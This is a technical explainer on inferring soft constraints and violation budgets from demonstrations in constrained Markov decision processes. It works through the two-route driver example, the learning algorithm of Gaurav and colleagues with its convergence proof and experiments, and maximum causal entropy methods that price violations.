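# Inferring soft constraints and violation budgets from demonstrations

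## What does it mean to tolerate violations up to a budget?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from recorded behaviour which limits an agent respects while it pursues a goal. This agent, called the demonstrator, may be a motorist whose car logs its speed or a robot under a skilled operator's control. Most early methods assumed that demonstrators never break their limits. A smaller, newer group allows for demonstrators who occasionally break them but keep the average amount of violation under some ceiling. For example, a motorist might drift over the speed limit for a minute on a typical trip but not accept ten minutes. The limit on the average is a soft constraint, and the ceiling is the demonstrator's budget.

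In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) presented what they believe to be the first method for recovering constraints of this kind. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) review the wider field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Nearly all of this work models the demonstrator's decisions as a constrained Markov decision process.

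### The constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error. It usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the location of a truck, and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

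An agent's aim is a high total reward, averaged over the chances of the environment and of its own choices. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E stands for the average over episodes that the policy π generates.

Gaurav's doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (2025), illustrates the model with a delivery truck. The truck can go from its warehouse to company A, B or C, for a reward of 5, 3 or 1, and then loses 1 on the trip to a second warehouse. Company A is the best choice, with a total of 4. If the truck weighs 300 kg on the way to A, 200 kg on the way to B and 100 kg on the way to C, and must never weigh more than 200 kg, the best choice becomes B, with a total of 2.

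A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the model. One is a cost function c(s, a), a non-negative number that says how much each action in each state counts as a violation. The other is the budget β. Write J_c(π) for the expected discounted total of the costs, with the same formula as for J_r. The agent's problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ β.

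The limit applies to an average over episodes. In the truck example, a driver who tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C carries 200 kg and earns 2 on average, the same as a driver who always goes to B. A limit on the average weight permits both drivers, but a limit on every trip rules out the coin-tosser, who overloads the truck on half of the days.

### Three readings of one limit

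Gaurav and colleagues explain soft constraints with the instruction "do not use more than 3 units of energy". This could mean that no episode may use more than 3 units, which is a hard constraint. It could mean that the average over episodes must not exceed 3 units, which is the soft constraint of the constrained decision problem. Or it could mean that an episode must stay within 3 units with probability at least δ, which is a probabilistic constraint, or chance constraint.

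Two small cases show how the readings differ. Suppose one policy leads with equal probability to episodes that use 1, 4 or 4 units, and another to episodes that use 3, 3 or 12.

| Reading of the limit | Condition | Uses of 1, 4, 4 | Uses of 3, 3, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | every episode uses at most 3 | breaks it | breaks it |
| Soft | the average use is at most 3 | keeps it (average 3) | breaks it (average 6) |
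| Probabilistic, δ = 0.6 | at least 60% of episodes use at most 3 | breaks it (33%) | keeps it (67%) |

At these numbers, neither the soft nor the probabilistic reading implies the other. The soft reading limits the average, which depends on how large each violation is, so one episode of 12 is enough to push it over the budget. The probabilistic reading limits only how often episodes go over, so an episode of 12 counts the same as an episode of 3.1.

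A hard constraint is a special case of a soft one. If costs are never negative, a budget of β = 0 is a ban, because the average cost can be zero only if every episode costs zero. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021), a policy can never take an action with a non-zero cost when β = 0, but it can when β is above zero, as long as the expected total cost stays within the budget. To put the hard energy limit into this form, the cost has to count only the units beyond the third, because a zero budget on energy use itself would forbid using any energy. The state must then include a running total of the energy used so far.

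Under the soft reading, the agent does not need such a running total. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) contains a proof that for any policy, including one that uses its whole history, there is a policy that uses only the current state and has the same discounted state-action visit frequencies, and therefore the same J_r and J_c. So an agent with a soft constraint gains nothing by violating less once it has already violated a lot in the current episode.

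Gaurav and colleagues point out that an agent in a stochastic environment can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so a hard constraint is too strict. A positive budget also allows for sensor noise and for lapses in the demonstrations.

### The price of a violation

A driver makes the same trip every day and can take one of two routes. The shortcut pays 10 and has a cost of 1, because it runs along a road that is closed to through traffic. The detour pays 6 and has a cost of 0. Each episode contains a single choice, so discounting plays no part. If the driver takes the shortcut with probability p, then

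J_r = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and J_c = p.

With a budget of β = 0.2, the driver can take the shortcut on at most 20% of trips. Reward rises with p, so the best policy sets p = 0.2 and earns 6.8 on average. The constraint is binding because without it the driver would take the shortcut every time and earn 10.

The standard way to solve such problems is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

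L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − β), with λ ≥ 0.

L is the expected total of a new reward, r − λc, plus the constant λβ. For each λ, one finds the policy that maximizes L, and then one chooses the λ that minimizes this maximum. The procedure respects the budget because a policy that exceeds it has a positive J_c − β, so raising λ lowers its L without limit. For a policy that stays within the budget, the smallest value of L over λ ≥ 0 is J_r, reached at λ = 0.

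In the two-route example, L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2). When λ is below 4, L is largest at p = 1, where it equals 10 − 0.8λ and falls as λ rises. When λ is above 4, L is largest at p = 0, where it equals 6 + 0.2λ and rises with λ. The two lines meet at λ = 4, where L is 6.8, which is also the best reward within the budget.

This λ is the reward that the driver gives up per unit of cost avoided. It is also the rate at which the best average reward rises with the budget. Raising β from 0.20 to 0.21, for example, raises that reward by 0.04, from 6.80 to 6.84. λ is 4 for every budget between 0 and 1. Above 1, the driver can take the shortcut every day without reaching the limit, so the constraint no longer binds and λ is 0. At a budget of exactly zero, any λ of 4 or more works, because each keeps the driver off the shortcut. In problems with many states, λ never rises as the budget grows, and it usually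 falls in steps, because an optimal agent first uses its budget where a violation brings the most reward.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

At λ = 4, the shortcut is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the detour. The driver is therefore indifferent between them, and every p from 0 to 1 gives the same total r − λc. The 20% figure comes from the budget alone.

This is a general feature of constrained problems. An ordinary Markov decision process, with a reward and no limit, always has an optimal deterministic policy, which takes one fixed action in each state. With a budget of 0.2, the driver's only deterministic policy is to take the detour every day, which earns 6, or 0.8 less than the best mixture.

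The mixing has a geometric explanation. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. J_r and J_c are both linear in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Without a budget, a linear objective reaches its maximum at one of these corners. The budget cuts the solid with a plane, which creates new corners where the plane crosses the edges. A point inside an edge is a mixture of the policies at its two ends, so the solution can be a mixture when it lies on the cut, as it often does.

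An optimal policy still needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if some policy satisfies all M constraints of a problem, then there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single constraint and a finite number of states, the agent needs to mix two actions in at most one state and can act deterministically in the rest.

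With a budget, the best policy in one state can also depend on how often the agent starts in other states, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process one policy is optimal from every starting point. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts. I restate its constraint here as a cost with a budget of 1. In the left state the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. In the right state it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and no cost. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) derives the same figure for this case. If only half of episodes start on the left, the best policy always moves right from there, because the average cost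 over all episodes is then exactly 1.

Giving the agent the reward r − λc, even with the right λ, doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the budget. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) calls the assumption that it does the scalarisation fallacy. In the two-route example, an agent that maximises r − 4c may take the shortcut every day, because both routes score equally. If λ is 3.9 it always takes the shortcut, and if λ is 4.1 it never does. *ReLOAD* shows that this can also affect training. Common algorithms adjust λ and the policy in turn, and the average over training converges to the right answer while the current policy may keep oscillating. In one run, a simulated walker with a limit on its height alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

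The remedy is to keep all the policies that tie for best at the right Lagrange multiplier and mix them so that expected violations exactly meet the budget. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) describes a planning method that does this. The method relies on strong duality, meaning that the Lagrangian value equals the true optimum. This holds when policies may randomise but can fail when they may not. In the two-route example, the Lagrangian value is 6.8 whether or not the driver can randomise, but a driver who cannot randomise achieves only 6.

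Szepesvári concedes that randomisation is hard to defend in practice, because people want explainable, reproducible decisions. Human demonstrators may not randomise either. A driver who takes the closed road on one trip in five may do so when late for work, a reason the record omits. Treating such variation as chance, as the model does, is a simplification.

In part of the literature, a "soft constraint" is a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost, with no limit on the total. According to Gaurav and colleagues, a 2021 method of this type by Glazier and colleagues learns a negative reward and adds it to the known one, but what it learns does not correspond to the soft constraints of constrained Markov decision processes. An agent with a fixed penalty of 3 per violation takes the shortcut every day, and nothing limits its total number of violations. From here on, "soft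 constraint" always means a limit on the expected total cost.

### The inverse problem

So far the cost and the budget were known and the behaviour was unknown. Inverse problems instead start from observed behaviour and infer the quantities that explain it. The best-known one is inverse reinforcement learning, which goes back to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. An observer has recordings of an agent that acts well, knows or can simulate the environment, and looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour optimal. Usually many reward functions would do so, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy optimal. Methods therefore need another rule for choosing among the candidates.

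In the inverse problem for soft constraints, we are given the reward r and demonstrations from a policy π_E, and we look for a cost function c and a budget β such that π_E maximises J_r(π) among the policies with J_c(π) ≤ β. In the two-route example, the observer might have a log of 1,000 trips, 200 of them by the shortcut, and know that the routes have rewards of 10 and 6. One correct answer is a cost of 1 for the shortcut, a cost of 0 for the detour and a budget of 0.2. A shortcut cost of 5 with a budget of 1 fits the log equally well, since multiplying the costs and the budget by the same positive factor leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged. Gaurav and colleagues use this freedom to set β in advance and learn only c.

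Researchers take the reward as known for two main reasons. The first is that, as Gaurav and colleagues note, it is difficult to say whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the payments in the example were unknown, the log would also fit a driver who earns the same on either route and has no limit. The second reason is convenience. Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks have the form "do this" while "not doing these other things". The main task is often easy to write down as a reward, such as a short travel time, while the list of things to avoid is long and partly unspoken. The designer can therefore supply the reward and leave only the list to be learned.

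Under this assumption, though, any error in the reward ends up in the inferred constraint. Suppose the shortcut's true reward is 7, because the driver dislikes its potholes, but the observer believes it is 10. The driver then gives up 1 unit of reward for each violation avoided, while the observer concludes that the driver gives up 4. The observer could not detect the mistake from the log of routes.

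Real demonstrators also make errors, so most methods do not assume a perfect optimiser. They assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

π(a | s) is proportional to exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and then continuing to choose actions in the same noisy way, and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. As τ approaches 0, the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser, and as τ approaches infinity, the choices become uniformly random. Liu and colleagues connect this model with bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for satisfactory decisions instead of the best ones.

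Under this model, randomness in the demonstrations can come from two sources, noise and a budget. In the two-route example, a noisy driver with no constraint takes the shortcut on 98% of trips at τ = 1 and on 73% at τ = 4. The share stays above 50% at any temperature because the shortcut has the higher reward. Noise alone therefore cannot produce the 20% share in the log, and the driver must also be responding to some cost. Noise also changes the price that the observer should infer. A perfect optimiser mixes the two routes only when they tie, which fixes the price at 4 for a shortcut with a cost of 1. A noisy driver mixes them at any price and would split trips evenly at a price of 4, so one who takes the shortcut on only 20% of trips must face a higher price.

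## How is a cost function learned when the budget is fixed in advance?

Since costs and budget scale together, Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget β in advance. Their algorithm then only has to learn the cost function from the known reward and a set of demonstrations.

### Making better-paid policies unaffordable

Inverse reinforcement learning usually alternates between finding the best policy for the current guess and correcting the guess, and this algorithm does the same. In its idealised form it keeps a set Π of all the policies found so far, which starts out empty, and repeats two steps:

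1. **Policy step.** Find the policy that maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ β under the current cost c, and add it to Π.
2. **Cost step.** Find the cost c that makes the smallest J_c(π) among the policies in Π as large as possible, subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ β.

The first step solves the ordinary constrained problem. The second step raises the cost of the policies the agent has found so far, Π, while keeping the demonstrator's cost within the budget β. It focuses on the lowest-cost policy in Π because that one is most likely to fall back under the budget. Once the lowest cost in Π exceeds β, every policy in Π is ruled out, and the next policy step has to produce a new one.

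In the two-route example, the driver takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. With β = 0.2 and an initial cost of zero everywhere, the first policy step yields an agent that takes the shortcut on every trip. The cost step then raises the shortcut's cost until the demonstrator's average cost per trip reaches the budget. The demonstrator incurs the cost on one trip in five, so the shortcut's cost rises to 1. The agent incurs it on every trip, so its average is 1, well over the budget. In the next policy step, the best policy within the budget takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, as the demonstrator does.

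The procedure has to stop at this point. If it ran another cost step, Π would include the demonstrator's policy, so no cost function could raise the smallest total cost in Π above 0.2. A flat cost of 0.2 on both routes would reach that maximum as well as the correct cost function does, but under a flat cost every policy fits the budget.

### The convergence theorem

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the idealised procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. Their theorem names one assumption, but the proof uses three:

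- the reward is never negative;
- there are finitely many policies;
- no other policy earns the same expected total reward as the demonstrator's.

In his thesis, Gaurav states the theorem with the first two instead. The proof there still needs the third, because it assumes that a policy different from the demonstrator's earns a different reward.

The argument goes by contradiction. With finitely many policies, the procedure must at some point stop finding new ones. Call the last policy π* and the final cost c*. The policy step ensures that J_c*(π*) ≤ β, and π* is in Π, so the smallest total in Π is at most β. Suppose that π* is not the demonstrator's policy, and consider the cost

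ĉ(s, a) = β · r(s, a) / J_r(π_E),

which is a rescaled copy of the reward. Under ĉ the demonstrator's total is exactly β, so the cost step could have chosen it. Now look at the policies in Π. Each was the best affordable one at a time when the demonstrator's policy was affordable too, so each earns at least J_r(π_E), and by the third assumption strictly more. Under ĉ more reward means more cost, so every policy in Π costs more than β. The cost step could therefore have pushed the smallest total above β, which contradicts the bound just derived.

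The theorem concerns behaviour and does not establish that the learned cost is the true one. Its proof uses a cost unrelated to what the demonstrator avoids.

Two of the assumptions can cause problems. The first is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward then doesn't change the ranking of policies. Gaurav and colleagues argue that this always holds, but when an episode can end early, for instance because the agent reaches its goal, a bonus for every step favours long episodes and can change which policy is best.

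The third assumption is especially hard to satisfy with soft constraints. It holds for the two-route driver because the reward 6 + 4p is different for every p. But if there is also a third road that pays 7 and has a cost of 0.5, different mixtures can earn the same reward. Taking the shortcut on 20% of trips and the detour on the rest is still optimal and still earns 6.8, but a driver who takes the third road on 80% of trips and the detour on 20% also earns 6.8, as do many other mixtures. A demonstrator with a binding budget earns less than the maximum, and with more than two ways to behave, many random mixtures earn that same reward. Only the second assumption can rule these out. Gaurav and colleagues defend it by pointing out that computers store policy parameters with finite precision. This is correct, but it leaves an enormous number of policies with almost equal rewards. The procedure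 may still find the demonstrator's policy, as it normally would with the three roads, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### From the procedure to a working algorithm

In practice the observer has recordings, not the policy π_E. The cost step is also a max-min problem over the set Π, which can grow very large, and gradient methods handle this poorly. Gaurav and colleagues instead combine the stored policies into a mixture π_mix and choose the cost that maximises J_c(π_mix), still keeping the demonstrator's total at or below β. They acknowledge that this gives up the convergence guarantee, but report that the algorithm converged in their experiments.

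Maximizing the average over Π can leave some of its policies unpenalized. Suppose Π contains two policies that each use a different closed road, and the demonstrator uses neither. Raising the cost of one road without limit raises the average without limit, while the other road's cost stays at zero and the next policy step returns to that road. The max-min version would have to raise both costs. Capping the cost helps because once one road reaches the cap, only raising the other's cost can increase the average further.

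The cost step now has an objective and a constraint. To handle the constraint, Gaurav and colleagues use the penalty method, which turns it into an extra term. They minimise

−J_c(π_mix) + w · ReLU( J_c(π_E) − β ),

where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The extra term vanishes while the demonstrator is within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess. The penalty weight w is a fixed setting of the training procedure. (They call it λ, but it is not the price of a violation.)

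The weight w must be large enough to keep the demonstrator within budget. Suppose the stored policies take the shortcut every day and the shortcut's cost has reached 1, where the demonstrator is exactly on budget. Raising the cost by 1 more improves the first term by 1 and puts the demonstrator 0.2 over budget. If w is below 5, the improvement exceeds the penalty, so the cost keeps rising. Gaurav and colleagues tried weights of 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 too small and settled on 15.

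In the policy step, Gaurav et al. set the penalty weight to zero. Before each update, they instead move the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers its expected cost J_c(π) until that cost is within the budget β. They then increase the policy's reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They report that a larger weight left the policy stuck where it met the budget but earned little reward.

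The more usual choice would have been a Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight during training. Gaurav and colleagues tried one for the cost step on a small gridworld. The multiplier oscillated, and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint was high at first and then fell. With the penalty method, the share did not fall. The Lagrangian version still recovered a noisy but reasonable cost, so the case against it is its instability. That share is also an odd measure for a soft constraint, which permits single demonstrations to exceed the budget. Gaurav and colleagues did use a Lagrangian in the policy step for the simulated robots and one of the driving tasks, because a highly optimised implementation was available.

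### Reweighting by likeness to the demonstrator

As training proceeds, the agent's trajectories start to overlap with the demonstrator's. One term of the objective then raises the cost of the shared states while the other lowers it, which slows learning. Gaurav and colleagues reduce this conflict by giving more weight to trajectories that do not resemble the demonstrations.

To measure resemblance, the method trains a normalising flow on the demonstrations. This neural network estimates the probability of a state-action pair, and the pair's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. A pair counts as unlike the demonstrator's when its surprise is more than one standard deviation above the average over the demonstrations. The weight of a trajectory is the share of its pairs that are unlike the demonstrator's, and the weight of a policy in the mixture is the average weight of its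 trajectories.

On the two-route log, with exact probabilities, the shortcut has a surprise of 1.61 and the detour 0.22. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.55, which puts the line at 1.05, so the shortcut counts as unlike the demonstrator, as intended. With two options, however, the rarer one is always above the line and the more common one below it. If a driver took the closed shortcut on 60% of trips, it would count as typical, and an agent that took it every day would get a weight of zero. The reweighting therefore suits demonstrators who rarely violate the constraint.

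Gaurav and colleagues tested these additions on four small tasks. With neither the mixture nor the reweighting, the algorithm tended to diverge or cycle on one gridworld. With only the mixture, it converged more slowly than with both on two tasks. On a third, all versions did about equally well. Gaurav and colleagues describe the gain from reweighting as minor, so the mixture appears to matter more.

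### Fixing the budget when costs cannot exceed 1

Gaurav and colleagues say that fixing β involves no loss of generality, with a footnote adding that the learned cost must be able to take arbitrary values. Their experiments don't meet this condition, because the cost is a neural network whose last layer is a sigmoid, which limits the output to between 0 and 1. They chose the sigmoid so that people can read the output as a degree of safety.

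With this cap, the choice of β matters. Suppose the true cost is c*, with a largest value m, and the true budget is β*. Fixing the budget at β calls for the cost (β/β*) · c*, and this stays at or below 1 only if

β ≤ β* / m.

For the two-route driver, β* is 0.2 and m is 1, so any fixed budget up to 0.2 is safe. With β = 0.1, for example, the algorithm can give the shortcut a cost of 0.5.

When the budget β is above 0.2, the correct cost function is out of reach. With β = 0.5, the shortcut would need a cost of 2.5, but the maximum is 1. At that maximum, with no cost on the detour, an agent can take the shortcut on half of its trips. The cost step can still reproduce the demonstrator's 20%, but only by assigning a cost to the detour as well. If the shortcut costs 1 and the detour 0.375, the demonstrator's total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and any more frequent use of the shortcut exceeds the budget.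 The learned cost then marks a legal road as a partial violation. At β = 1 or more, even this fails, because no cost between 0 and 1 can make a single trip exceed the budget, so the agent takes the shortcut every day.

Gaurav and colleagues trained on two 7-by-7 gridworlds with budgets of β = 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99. They expected larger budgets to give a less accurate cost function, with more states marked as costly, and they report that result. They support it with pictures of the learned costs, averaged over five training runs, but give no error figures.

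Their explanation is that a larger budget lets the agent visit more high-cost states. The cap on the network's output allows a more specific one. In these gridworlds the true cost is 1 in the forbidden cells and 0 elsewhere. For a budget of 2.99 or 5.99 to impose the same constraint as 0.99, the forbidden cells would need a cost of about 3 or 6. But the network can output at most 1, so a route through a single forbidden cell exceeds a budget of 2.99 only if at least two other cells on it also have a cost.

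Some of the lost accuracy may be an artefact of the measure. Gaurav and colleagues score a learned cost by its mean squared difference from the true one, but Gaurav notes in the thesis that this error can be arbitrarily large between a cost and an equivalent multiple of it. The extra marked states are a more serious fault. They do no harm as long as the agent stays in the same gridworld with the same reward. But Gaurav gives reuse in other environments as a main reason to learn constraints, and there a harmless cell with a high cost would needlessly be off limits.

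This suggests choosing a small β, but Gaurav, who later extended the method to probabilistic constraints, found that learning can become difficult as β approaches zero.

### Which budget produced the demonstrations?

In most of the experiments, Gaurav and colleagues trained an artificial demonstrator by constrained reinforcement learning with the true cost. They used it to generate the demonstrations and made sure that the average total cost was at or below β "for the specific environment". This appears to be the same β they gave to the learning algorithm. If so, the true cost already had the right scale for the network, and the algorithm received the demonstrator's limit as an input.

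That leaves the runs with budgets of 2.99 and 5.99 hard to interpret. Gaurav and colleagues do not say whether they made new demonstrations for them. If they kept the old ones, the experiment shows what happens when the observer's budget is too large. If they made new ones, the demonstrators were also freer to violate the constraint, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The table lists the budgets and the error of the learned cost. I calculated the third column, which gives the number of time steps an agent can spend at a cost of 1 from the start of an episode before it exceeds the budget. The calculation uses Gaurav and colleagues' discount factors (1 in the gridworlds, 0.99 elsewhere). In the two CartPole tasks, a cart has to balance a pole and follow a rule about its position or direction. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that must not run backwards.

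| Task | Chosen β | Full-cost steps covered | Longest episode | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.99 | 0 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Gridworld B | 0.99 | 0 | 50 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, move right | 50 | 68 | 200 | 0.02 |
| CartPole, middle | 30 | 35 | 200 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 5 | 5 | 500 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 16 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Car following (HighD) | 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 | true cost unknown |
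| Lane change (ExiD) | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | true cost unknown |

If every value were 0 or 1, an error of 0.08 would mean that 8% of state-action pairs were wrong. On all six tasks with a known cost, the errors are lower than those of the two methods Gaurav and colleagues used for comparison, one of which learns hard constraints.

The budgets differ a lot in what they permit. Gaurav and colleagues chose 0.99 for the gridworlds to rule out every state with a cost of 1. That works for an agent that follows the same path in every episode, but under a soft constraint, an agent that varies its path may enter one such cell in 99% of its episodes and stay within the budget. The CartPole budgets are deliberately large because the cart may start in the forbidden region and need time to leave it. The CartPole tasks are the clearest tests of a soft constraint in the set, because violations are a normal part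 of the demonstrated behaviour.

For CartPole, Ant and HalfCheetah, Gaurav and colleagues chose the budget β by trying two values each, which requires some way to judge the result. The reported budgets also differ within Gaurav's thesis, where the main text gives 20 for both CartPole tasks and 15 for Ant, while the appendix repeats the original publication's values of 50, 30 and 5.

### Slippery gridworlds

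Gaurav and colleagues also ran the method on a version of Gridworld A with a slippery floor, where the agent moves, with some probability, in a random direction other than the one it chose. They also measured how far the learned policy's distribution of state visits was from the demonstrator's, based on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

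| Slip probability | Error of the learned cost | Distance between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

A little slipping made the learned cost four times more accurate. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because an agent that slips reaches more states and so gives the algorithm evidence about more of them. With more slipping the demonstrations become noisier, and at 0.5 the error is back to its value without slipping. The match in behaviour worsens steadily as slipping increases, so in this experiment a more accurate cost did not bring better imitation. These results come from a single gridworld with five runs per setting.

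### Recorded drivers

Two further experiments use real traffic. HighD is a set of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded over German highways. Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 of them, all from one scenario, to learn a cost that depends on a car's speed and its centre-to-centre distance to the car in front. The learned cost implies a gap of roughly 60 to 80 metres at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres at 144 km/h, which is about 3 to 4 seconds at either speed.

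This is a plausible rule, and the algorithm had no prior information that the gap should grow with speed. But the two comparison methods found a similar rule, with gaps of 4 to 4.5 seconds at the higher speed, so we can learn little about soft constraints as such from this result. The budget of 0.1 also leaves almost no room for violations, since a single full-cost step at the start of an episode would use ten times that amount. The method's clearest advantage is that it avoided a mistake of the comparison methods, which assigned a high cost to some very large gaps that are not dangerous. Gaurav and colleagues think this is because their cost step explicitly keeps the demonstrators' total cost low.

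The second experiment uses about 1,000 lane changes from ExiD, a similar collection. The learned cost depends on the distance to the target lane and the sideways speed, and it is high when a car moves away from that lane. At a distance of 10 metres it permits only movement towards the lane at 1 metre per second or more, and at 2.5 metres it permits movement in either direction. Neither comparison method found a satisfactory cost. But the learned constraint is hard to tell apart from the goal of the task, because a driver trying to reach a lane will move towards it even without a constraint.

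Gaurav's thesis presents this as a constraint that changes over time with the traffic, since three of the learned cost's inputs describe surrounding vehicles. The data weaken this claim, because the selected lane changes were those with no other vehicles around. A cost with five inputs is also hard to inspect, and the plots show two of them with the others held constant. A later chapter addresses this difficulty by using the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to choose the cost's inputs.

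Both driving experiments treat many different motorists as one demonstrator with one budget, and both supply a reward that nobody has checked against what the motorists wanted. They also treat the recorded driving as optimal. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given imperfect demonstrations, their method would find some other constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. In the two-route example, the noisy driver with no constraint took the shortcut on 73% of trips at τ = 4. With β = 0.2, the idealised procedure would give the shortcut a cost of about 0.27, because 0.73 × 0.27 is about 0.2. It would reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, but would attribute the driver's mistakes to a constraint.

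## How does maximum causal entropy put a price on violations?

Unlike Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm, another group of methods assumes from the start that the demonstrator is noisily rational. These methods don't need a budget as an input. They search for the price λ at which a noisy agent violates constraints as often as the demonstrator did. They model the noise with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random of all the behaviours that fit the data.

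### Whose randomness?

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is the average of −log(probability) over the possible outcomes, so a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. An episode is unpredictable because the agent picks actions at random and also because the environment responds at random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of a whole episode is the sum of these two contributions. Causal entropy is the agent's contribution alone:

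H(π) = E[ −log π(a₀ | s₀) − γ log π(a₁ | s₁) − γ² log π(a₂ | s₂) − … ]

Suppose two roads give the same reward, and one has a traffic light that is red half the time but never affects the reward. There are three possible trips: the plain road, the other road with a green light, and the other road with a red light. Maximising the entropy of whole episodes makes these trips equally likely, so the driver takes the road with the light two times out of three. Maximising causal entropy gives an even split, as one would expect of a driver with no reason to prefer either road. At τ = 1, an observer who saw an even split but assumed whole-episode entropy would wrongly infer a penalty of 0.69 on the road with the light.

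A popular formula has a more serious flaw. It makes the probability of an episode proportional to exp(total reward / τ) times the probabilities of the environment's moves. Gleave and Toyer prove that this agrees with causal entropy when the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, it makes gambles too likely, because it treats the driver as able to choose a lucky outcome at a small loss of reward. Suppose one road gives a reward of 10 on one trip in ten and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 6. A noisily rational driver with τ = 1 takes the gamble on 0.7% of trips, because its average reward is only 1. The formula predicts 85%, since a lucky trip has a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰, over five times the e⁶ of the safe road. An observer who applied the formula to a sensible driver's log would need a penalty of about 6.7 to explain why the driver avoids the gamble.

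In constraint learning, a method built on whole-episode entropy can therefore mistake ordinary caution for a rule. Liu and colleagues list two methods that use causal entropy instead. The older one, by McPherson and others (2021), adds constrained states one at a time and sets a threshold for how often the agent may enter each. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, so it works only when there are few of them. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), introduces the other, MCE-ICRL, which also handles continuous states and actions.

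### From a price to a policy

Suppose for the moment that the cost c and the price λ are known. The agent then maximises

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π) + τ H(π).

At the last step of an episode, in state s, this means choosing the action probabilities that maximise the sum over actions of π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) ]. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain. That requires Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) to be the same number for every action. Call this number V(s). Then

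π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ ), with V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp( Q(s, b) / τ ).

V is a soft maximum. It lies a little above the largest Q and approaches it as τ approaches 0. The same argument works at each earlier step, with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. So the agent behaves like the noisily rational demonstrator introduced earlier, but with r − λc in place of r, and with a Q that also counts the entropy of later choices. The average over s′ is a plain average, so good and bad luck count in proportion to their probability. With the whole-episode formula, the last term would be τ log E[ exp(V(s′)/τ) ] (for γ = 1), in which the best outcome dominates.

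In the two-route example, Q is 10 − λ for the shortcut and 6 for the detour. If the driver takes the shortcut on a share p of trips, the odds p/(1 − p) equal exp((4 − λ)/τ), and therefore

λ = 4 + τ ln( (1 − p) / p ).

For p = 0.2 and τ = 1, the penalty for a violation is 4 + ln 4, or about 5.39. An exactly optimal driver with the same log faces a penalty of 4, so the noise adds 1.39.

| Share of trips by the shortcut | Price, exact optimiser | Price, τ = 1 | Price, τ = 4 |
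|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 4 | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| 0% | 4 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

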